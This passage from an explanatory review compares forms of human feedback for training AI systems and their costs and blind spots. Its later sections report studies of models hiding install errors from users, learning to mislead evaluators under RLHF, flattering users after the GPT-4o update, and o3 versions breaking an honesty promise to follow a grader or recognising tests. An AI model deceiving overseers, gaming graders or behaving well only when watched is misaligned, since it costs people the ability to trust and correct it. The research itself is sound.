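| Preference pairs per prompt | 7.4 | 6 | 0.95 |

The two 100% figures follow from the design, since the annotators kept correcting until the answer was good enough. With ranking, they had only four answers to rank for each prompt, and for 10 of the 21 prompts none was good enough. The rankings took about 14,400 seconds in total and produced 11 usable answers, or about 1,300 seconds each.

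Ranking, whose main purpose is to collect preferences, does poorly by that calculation. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but they contain less information than six separate choices, because four answers have only 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits. With onPanda, correcting an answer also produces a pair, since the answer before the correction is worse than the final one.

Fixing the first wrong token was faster than editing partly because mistakes repeat. If a model describes a dog as a cat, it tends to keep mentioning the cat, and an editor has to find every mention. With onPanda, the annotator fixes the first mention, and the model usually stays consistent with the correction.

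Hand editing also made the answers less like the model's own writing. Their perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model, was 36% higher than that of the model's ordinary answers. It stayed within 1% for the other two methods. Developers often want training examples that the model could plausibly have written, but low perplexity doesn't show that an answer is accurate, because a model can also give high probability to its own mistakes. The evidence on quality is mixed. GPT-5.5 chose the onPanda answers in 66.7% of its comparisons with the other tools' answers. People chose them over the hand-edited answers in 54.8% of pairs, which is close to an even split.

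Yang and colleagues compared whole tools, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback's form from that of the interface. For example, onPanda colours each word by its probability, which one annotator said made it quicker to find what to fix, but the same colouring might have helped with editing too. The workload ratings came from the same three people, who work for the institution that built the tool, though none had developed it. Nobody trained a model on the results, so the study doesn't show how much a model would learn from the feedback in return for the annotators' effort.

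StepFun, the company behind the tool, has also used it in about 132,000 production sessions. In the answers that annotators accepted, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, and annotators picked 2.1% from its suggestions and typed 0.9%. Annotators still had to read the rest, so these shares don't measure how much they worked. The sessions took nearly 23,000 hours. A typical session lasted less than two minutes for images and audio but 31 minutes for AI agents, whose work involves many steps and tool calls.

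The method suits answers with few mistakes. If something is wrong every few words, the annotator keeps stopping and might as well rewrite the text. People also disagree about where an answer first goes wrong. When four annotators independently corrected the same 21 answers, any two picked exactly the same place only 31% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. When they picked the same place, they chose the same replacement 69% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, since there can be several sensible places to start repairing a clumsy sentence.

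### Does more detailed feedback teach more?

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) measured both people's time and what models learned. The 149 participants had 30 minutes to check one-sentence descriptions of up to 100 short video clips. Half of the descriptions contained errors. Each participant used one of four methods throughout. For example, if a description said that someone was carrying bags of books upstairs but the clip showed paper towels, one group could only answer "no", another marked the wrong words, a third replaced them, and a fourth could rewrite the sentence freely.

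The researchers then trained two vision–language models, which take in both video and text, to judge whether a description matched its clip.

| Feedback | Time it took people | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Least | 80% | 65% |
| Marking wrong words | More | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | Most | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | Most | 90% | 75% |

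Marking words took significantly longer than answering yes or no, but neither model learned more from it. The researchers suspect that people disagreed about which words to mark, a problem that yes-or-no answers didn't have. Of the two slowest methods, which didn't differ significantly in time, free text gave better results.

It is hard to tell from these accuracies how much either model learned about matching text to video. The test set had only 10 clips, and the prompts included the user's feedback, so a model could have answered correctly by reading that the user had said "no".

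In another experiment, Shahriari and colleagues had a language model turn each person's feedback into a corrected sentence, hoping to get the benefit of free text with less effort from people. The result depended on how detailed the feedback was. Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82% when people replaced words, but it fell by 18 points when they only marked words and by 39 when they only answered yes or no. A language model given only "no" has to invent what was in the clip. It can act on "less formal" from general knowledge, but it can't work out that the person in the clip was carrying paper towels.

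Free text also wore people out. It earned the highest quality scores for most of the session, but in the last quarter its scores fell below those for marking and replacing words. People writing free text had probably started to rush, since by then they were working faster than those replacing words. Over a long session, a developer might get more from word replacement, which people kept up more steadily. The scores aren't quite comparable, since free text could earn extra credit for added details while a yes-or-no answer scored either 0 or 1. The researchers also excluded 13 people with average scores below 60%, which may hide some of the worst fatigue.

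### When giving feedback is physical work

For someone with paralysis, even clicking through a list of choices can be exhausting. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot fetching things in a kitchen. They gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Everyone tried all three methods, in varying order.

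A questionnaire that asked for the right setting in each situation took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Free comments, by speech or text, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing pairs of settings required 153 choices, and people had made about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

People rated the comparisons as more work than the free comments on every part of the workload questionnaire. They also rated the comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the settings questionnaire, although the comments took longer. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction in workload significant but don't report a statistical test.

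The researchers asked users to compare every possible pair, which is close to the worst case for comparisons. A system that picked the most informative pairs would need fewer, though the researchers think it would still be too demanding for these users. The settings questionnaire could be short because the robot had only three things to adjust. A questionnaire about every way an email could differ would be much longer. Users could keep their comments short because a language model turned reactions such as "it's too fast" into rules about when to slow down. Participants and occupational therapists mostly approved of the rules, but nobody compared the robot's resulting behaviour across the three methods.

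Comparisons did better against physical teaching. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people chose between pairs of motions to teach a simulated robot to carry a mug of coffee. The researchers compared their workload with that of 12 people who had guided a real arm by hand in an earlier study by the same team.

| Workload | Choosing between motions | Guiding the arm |
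|---|---|---|
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Physical demand only | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Everything except physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Choosing was clearly less physically demanding, and this was the only statistically significant difference. The study offers no good evidence that choosing also took less mental effort, though with 12 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), describes the workload as generally low, perhaps because participants had no time pressure, so a harder task might show a larger difference between the two forms.

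Giving feedback on text usually takes little physical effort. If the main advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that nobody has to move a robot arm, the manager gains little from using comparisons when she deals with Tom's email. She may still save the effort of composing a sentence, but the robot study didn't test that.

### Why the same form can be cheap or expensive

In these studies, feedback took the most time or effort when people had to produce the correction by hand. Editing was the slowest method in the onPanda study, the two methods that involved typing were the slowest with the video clips, and guiding the arm was the most physically demanding. Feedback took less time or effort when a model produced most of the correction, either by continuing a corrected answer or by turning a spoken complaint into a rule.

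Results for comparisons differ between studies. The people who taught the simulated robot found them easy, but the people with paralysis found them too demanding. The onPanda annotators found ranking more tiring than fixing tokens, even though the median times were almost the same. Much of the difference probably comes from what people had to compare and how often. One task involved ten choices between short motions, another involved 153 choices, and a third involved choosing among four long descriptions. One onPanda annotator complained of having to keep a very long context in mind while ranking.

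Free text also seemed to take little effort in one study and a lot in another, but people were doing different things with it. The users with paralysis could say whatever came to mind, in as few as four words, while the people watching video clips often had to compose a whole corrected sentence. Both are text, but a remark can be little more than a direction, while a rewrite is close to a demonstration.

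The choice of questions also affects how much work people have to do. *CRED* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people answered comparisons that a robot selected in three ways. Median workload ranged from 1.83 to 2.67, and the least tiring method also recovered people's goals best in a navigation task. In the mug experiment, telling people which aspect of the motions to compare significantly reduced their workload. Selecting the questions more cleverly improved what the robot learned but had no effect on workload. The manager would probably find it easier to compare two drafts if the assistant told her that they differed only in tone.

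The comments from users with paralysis are the closest these experiments came to comparing directions with judgements. They suggest that a few remarks can take less effort than a long series of choices, but they don't show that one remark takes less effort than one choice, which is closer to the comparison the manager faces.

Having to supply the answer may also change how people check. In the experiment on emissions tables, it led people to let more errors through. In the video study, people who replaced wrong words scored no worse than people who only answered yes or no. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the first result, because the scores measured different things and the replacing group already had the suspicious words in front of them, with no table of figures to search.

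### Six forms in simulation

Few people would sit through thousands of trials with every form of feedback, so Metz and colleagues simulated the feedback. In 2025 they tested six forms in ten environments, including simulated bodies that walked, hopped or swam, a robot arm, and cars in traffic. Four of the forms were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which gave a score to a whole type of situation and action, and comparisons between two descriptions. For each form, the researchers generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, trained a reward model on them and then used it to train a policy.

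The two descriptive forms generally produced the best policies, but demonstrations did best for the swimming body. Other forms often matched or beat ordinary comparisons, which counts against the common assumption that comparisons are the natural default. Comparisons still performed relatively well with much less feedback. The test's design may partly explain this, because the rating scale and the descriptions came from the full dataset and didn't necessarily suit a small sample of it.

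Metz and colleagues also added errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions lost the least accuracy, while those trained on ratings or comparisons lost more. The errors often harmed the policies less than the reward models, and moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between pairs that were almost equally good.

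A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the policy trained on it would perform. With the simulated humanoid, demonstrations produced a reward model that agreed poorly with the true reward but trained a nearly expert policy. Studies such as *CRED* measured learning by how closely the inferred goal matched the true one, so their results may not show how well a policy would perform.

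To correct a stretch of behaviour in these experiments, an expert policy started from the same situation and performed its own version, up to 50 steps long. The researchers kept it if it scored higher than the original. This is like answering the draft to Tom with a complete email by a professional writer instead of "less formal". The same expert performances also served as the demonstrations. The only difference was that the reward model compared corrections with the learner's own attempts and demonstrations with random behaviour. The results therefore can't show how much a system learns from a small correction, let alone from a bare direction.

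The simulation can't show which form of feedback takes people the least effort, because it gave every form the same number of examples and ignored the work of providing them. In practice, someone could probably make many comparisons in the time it takes to perform one expert demonstration. The descriptions gave the learner an even greater advantage, because a program produced them by grouping similar situations and averaging their true rewards. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real people would find such feedback hard to provide.

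Simulated people are sometimes a reasonable substitute for real ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated robot behaviour and, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to motions with similar true scores. Yet policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse or better than those trained on simulated ones. The participants generally didn't find rating difficult. These results give some support for using simulated ratings, but not for simulating corrections with an expert who always has a full replacement ready.

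### When mixing forms helped

Combining different forms of feedback gave uneven results, as did combining several readings of one edit. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models. For a simulated running animal, this worked as well as the best single form of feedback and much better than the typical one. For a walking body, it did no better than the average single form.

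Including one weak form of feedback can make a mixture worse. In an earlier experiment with the running animal, corrections taught the least of five forms. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its forms alone, and mixtures of three also improved when they excluded corrections. A developer who doesn't know which form is weak might do better to test each one separately before averaging them.

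When forms of feedback are used one after another, each can fill gaps left by the last. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, under its model of how people demonstrate, a robot learns at least as much by starting with demonstrations and then asking for preferences as it would in the reverse order. Demonstrations give a rough idea of the whole task, and the robot can then ask about whatever remains unclear. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration followed by ten preferences, and the robot learned more than it had from the demonstration alone, which is unsurprising because it also received more feedback.

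Merker and colleagues found that preferences can help with the parts of a task that demonstrations neglect. People often demonstrate one part well and neglect another, for instance by keeping a mug upright but carrying it too close to someone. The researchers' robot relies on the demonstrations for the parts people taught well and asks for preferences about the rest. In simulation, it did 13% better after five questions than a standard method that relied on all of the demonstrations equally. In the experiment with real people, the researchers told the robot which part had been neglected, so it succeeded without having to work that out.

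Questions can focus people too narrowly on the neglected part. In the simulations, progress stalled when every question directed attention to the same feature, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly complained of being unsure how much the feature should count.

A system can also ask for whichever form of feedback takes the person the least effort and still resolves its uncertainty. Hagenow and Shah (2025) tested this in *REALM* with a robot that placed a key-shaped object in a holder and then in one of two bins. The robot had no camera, so it sometimes needed help. It predicted many possible next movements. If these fell into two clear groups, it asked the person to choose left or right. If they varied mainly in one respect, such as the angle of the gripper, it asked for a correction to that alone. If they varied in many ways, it handed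 over control.

Ten people used both this system and one that could only hand over control. With the mixed system, they finished faster and gave significantly less input, although the measure counted each moment of full control as five times as much input as a moment of correction. Workload didn't differ significantly, so handling three kinds of request apparently didn't cancel out the savings. Seven people preferred the mixed system, while the others liked having a single mode and more control. The robot didn't learn from this help, so it would need to ask the same questions next time.

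## Which faults does each form miss?

People can report only the faults they notice. If the manager never checks the date in the email to Tom, no form of feedback from her will show that the date is wrong. But the forms differ in how much they convey about the faults people do notice, and some make faults easier to notice.

The table compares the forms on seven kinds of fault. It assumes that the person reads the whole output, responds honestly and straight away, and sees only what the system shows her. Directional corrections, magnitude corrections and edits share a column because they catch and miss the same kinds.

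| Fault | Correction | Preference judgement | Correctness verdict | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible slip | Shows what is wrong | Shows it only if another option lacks it | Shows that something is wrong | Avoids it without reporting it |
| A fault in every option shown | Shows it | Misses it | Shows that something is wrong | Avoids it without reporting it |
| A fault the person can't see | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes avoids it |
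| Harm that appears later | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A consideration nobody raised | Only if it occurs to her | Only if an option includes it | Only if it occurs to her, and without naming it | Only if it occurs to her |
| Flattery | Usually misses it | Often rewards it | Misses it unless she checks the facts | Avoids it |
| Good behaviour only under test | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

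Suppose the draft opens with "Dear Mr Hail". A correction identifies the misspelt name, while "This is wrong" leaves a developer to look for it. A choice between two drafts helps only if the other draft spells the name correctly. If both misspell it, the choice doesn't reflect the mistake unless the manager can also reject both. If she writes her own email, she'll spell Tom's name correctly, but a developer would have to compare her email with the assistant's to find out how often the assistant misspells names.

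Suppose the assistant says it has booked a meeting room when it hasn't. Nothing in the draft looks wrong, so the manager can't object to it in any form. If she books the room herself, she will find out whether it is free. Doing a task can reveal facts that a report of it leaves out. It won't always help, because a mistake in her calendar would also end up in an email she wrote herself.

Some harm happens only after people have given feedback. A joke in the email may offend Tom on Thursday, and an assistant that always reassures its users may harm them over months. A later complaint can still be useful, but someone has to connect it to the output that caused the harm.

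Preference judgements have an advantage when the draft leaves something out. Suppose 12 March is a public holiday where Tom lives. The manager could ask the assistant to check whether he is working that day, but nothing in the draft would remind her to. A second draft that asks Tom whether the date suits him might remind her. If she doesn't think of the holiday and neither draft prompts her to, every form of feedback misses it.

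Flattery is hard to correct through feedback because the person likes it. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Few people would write a correction asking the system to agree with them less. A verdict on correctness offers some protection if the person looks up the facts. Flattery can't influence a demonstration, because the person isn't reacting to the system's output, but the system will copy any mistaken beliefs the person holds.

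Finally, a system might behave well only when it expects someone to evaluate it. Feedback would then cover only its good behaviour. In an essay on automating AI safety research, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Every form in the table evaluates or replaces an output, so developers need other evidence to detect this fault, such as how they trained the system or how it acts when it doesn't expect to be watched.

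### When the person sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what a system learns when people compare pieces of work they can see only in part. In its main example, an AI agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on the card. The user sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, which records any error, or suppress the error messages.

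The drivers are worth 1 to the user. A working CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values the log at −2, the average of −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for not trying.

| Result | True value | Value it appears to have |
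|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | −5 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, recording errors is worth 3.5 on average, and she values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 3, but she values it at 4.5. Training on her choices therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, even though she dislikes this and already suspects it half the time. Recording errors would look better to her only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

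Being that suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, for a total of 1. If the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Attempting the installation with the errors showing is worth −2.5, so she prefers it. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message proves it hid nothing.

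Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training based on the log the user sees favours a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of the two. They also tried telling the learning system what the user could see, which led to the best policy in three of four test cases. The agent still learned to hide errors in the first case above, where the user thought a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so her choices can't show what she thinks of suppressing them.

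The analysis covers comparisons, but a user who gives directions has much the same difficulty. Seeing no mention of CUDA, she might say "install CUDA as well". This is sensible and would get her another attempt, but she would have said the same to an agent that had never tried, so it doesn't teach the agent that hiding the error was wrong. The direction "always show me the errors" would teach that, but she would have to think of it.

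### When training makes errors more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used small models that are now old. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs.

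For the reading questions, they trained the model against one of two reward models, the first built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena and the second from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests available.

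Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers the models gave before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
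|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on testing, and the programs tended to pass those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

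Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The software had cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Training therefore strongly encouraged the model to sound right while giving it little chance to learn to answer correctly.

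They reran the version based on general preferences with complete passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They did find that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in normal training.

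That criticism seems right. The trained models did mislead real people, who had the whole passage in front of them, but the study can't show that ordinary training would have produced such models. Together, the two experiments fit the theory of Lang and colleagues rather well, since training improved accuracy only when the judge could see the facts.

Other studies have found misleading language after training on people's reactions. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a marketplace-based test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, one model went from about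 one fabricated claim per game to more than six. That reward is more extreme than approval, since nobody judged whether the answers were good.

### What happened to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

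The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't isolate the effect of the new reward, so we can't attribute the whole episode to it.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other tests also looked good, but none measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

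The testers' vague unease turned out to be more useful than the users' ratings. A company that trusted only measurable feedback would have had only the ratings to rely on. Still, although several testers worried about the model's tone and style, nobody in that round of testing named flattery as the problem.

A thumbs up can also miss flattery, because it records how an answer felt at the time, and flattery usually feels fine at first. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

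### Models that work for the grader

A system that learns to please its judge may behave well for as long as the judge wants good behaviour, so developers would have trouble telling it apart from a system that cares about the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

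Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. In the test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

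| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly followed the grader, whichever way the documents described it, so its honesty in the second case was poor evidence that it valued honesty. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests of style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. There was little change when users and developers disagreed and no grader was involved.

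OpenAI doesn't release models in this state, and o3 is an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But they show that training can unintentionally make a model more sensitive to what earns approval. The grader in that run was a program, and a person who gives verdicts or chooses between answers plays a similar role.

Testing for this is difficult too. When Højmark and colleagues simply told models what the grader and the users wanted, some recognised the setup as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because the grader would reward that. A person reviewing only its answers would have seen a model that put users first.

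### Do corrections avoid these problems?

A system rewarded for reducing edits earns as much for a draft whose faults nobody notices as for a draft with no faults. Training on corrections has this problem even though it seems safer than training on approval, because a person has to find something wrong before she can correct it.

Suppose a report has ten errors and readers normally fix eight. Halving the errors leaves five, of which readers fix four. A more fluent version might keep all ten errors but read so smoothly that readers fix only three. Training that rewards fewer edits will favour the fluent version, even though it has twice as many errors.

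Training can go wrong in this way only if the reward rises when people edit less and people overlook some faults more than others. The system must also happen to produce outputs whose faults are hard to spot, and for at least some tasks, producing these must be easier than producing correct ones.

Some of these premises have support. Treating edits as a cost, as in the analysis by Misra and colleagues, rewards a lack of editing by design, and so does their method of choosing among three policies. People's attention is also uneven, as the emissions tables showed. In *QE4PE* (2025), translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian, and those who saw highlights on possible errors made more than twice as many edits as those who didn't. How often a translation was left unchanged also depended a good deal on the translator. A lack of edits can therefore reflect the editor as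 much as the text. The programs that passed people's tests suggest that a system can arrive at outputs with hidden faults, although the reward there came from tests, not edits.

A correction does at least show where a fault is. When the manager changes 19 to 12, the developer learns that the assistant gets dates wrong and can check all the other dates it has written. This could uncover mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, and a thumbs down wouldn't prompt the same check. But corrections don't help with a kind of fault that no user has ever noticed.

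The danger also depends on how the system learns. If it treats an edited text as better than the original and learns nothing from drafts that come back unchanged, it gets no direct reward for hiding a fault. If its reports contain eight visible errors and two hidden ones, perfect learning from corrections would remove the eight and leave the two. The reports would be much better, but a developer who monitors quality by counting edits would see none and might conclude that the reports were perfect. The same can happen with directions if the developer treats a lack of directions as success.

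The claim that corrections are harder to game than approval is plausible, but no study appears to have tested whether training on people's corrections makes a system's faults harder to spot. Wen and colleagues asked people only whether an answer was correct, and they list other forms of feedback as an open question. Misra and colleagues had no human editors. A direct test would train copies of one model on verdicts, choices and edits from the same people, using tasks with known answers, and count the errors that new readers miss.

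### Can AI help people notice more?

An AI system could point out faults that people would otherwise miss. Once the manager reads that the date in the calendar is 12 March, she can use any form of feedback to correct the error. The results so far are mixed. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT found bugs better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Critiques can also include faults that don't exist, and a model that tries to find every fault tends to report more of these.

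Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose dividing the judging between people and AI. They tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate, and the share of matching verdicts was used as its confidence. People took over the sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, about one in seven. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

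| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so the help achieved little overall. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, they had to reach their own conclusion. Their accuracy then rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong.

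The raters got better with practice, and in a later round the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

Jain and other researchers then tried the idea on a wider range of tasks in two follow-up studies. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the AI was least sure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they didn't get significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes.

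*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 safety questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. People and AI were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78% of the time. Errors also overlapped less between people and an AI than between two AI models, which is a good reason to keep people involved even when another AI would be cheaper.

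That advantage was smaller when people had AI help. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% after seeing three possible answers from a similar model. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the help, so other differences may explain part of the drop. Methods for deciding whether to trust the person or the AI did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever was better overall.

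An overseer who agrees with the AI more often can therefore look more accurate but be less useful. The faults that matter most for oversight are those the AI misses, and in these two studies the AI's help did little or nothing to expose them. Showing evidence without a verdict looks like the most promising approach, but the only test here was on fact-checking.

A critic of the proposal by Jain and colleagues objected that people are inconsistent even under good conditions, and that their conclusions change with what they happen to have read or how an argument is framed. On this view, the goal should be for an AI to learn a version of human values that holds up despite inconsistency and disagreement, not to make human judges more accurate. The critic added that an AI good at prediction could work out what a committee would say about a plan without the committee meeting, and that asking real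 people might even be worse, because an AI can manipulate them.

The researchers replied that someone still has to check whether the AI's predictions are right, which takes some kind of human input. They agreed that people can be mistaken about their own values and that "accuracy" may be a misleading word to use about values. The fact-checking experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it had a reference answer for each sentence to compare with the raters' verdicts, and a prediction about what people would want has no such answer unless somebody asks them.

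## Should people approve each step or step in when needed?

Suppose the manager lets an AI agent arrange the project meeting by reading calendars, booking a room, updating the project schedule and sending invitations. She could approve or reject each action before the agent takes it, which amounts to a correctness verdict given in advance. Or she could watch it work and interrupt with a correction, such as "a smaller room", when something looks wrong. If she approves each action, nothing happens without her consent, but she has to judge dozens of mostly trivial actions. If she only watches, she gives much less feedback, but the agent carries on with any mistake she doesn't notice.

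### What users of a coding agent do

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands for its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised it at a time when it asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.)

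Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check actions in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against rules that would require people to approve every action.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let the agent work without interruption in more than 90% of turns. Many interruptions have little to do with faults. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

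In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for most individual and team subscribers so that an automated check, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users approved 97% of permission requests, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. The requests also interrupted their work and left them with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

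### What a 97% approval rate can mean

If 3 in 100 requests deserve a refusal, a perfectly attentive user approves 97% of requests, but so does a user who refuses 3% at random. To tell the two apart, researchers need requests they know are bad.

Anthropic compared human approval with an automated check in a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the tester received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

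| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. This is good evidence that inattention explains much of the high approval rate, though the testers didn't have their own projects at risk and might have been more careful at work. Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people act safely, but notes that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

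Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the comparison may exaggerate its effect, because testers who approve requests hastily could also get through more of them.

Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, and 67% among the rest. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This last difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

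Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than single commands, because a plan contains more to disagree with.

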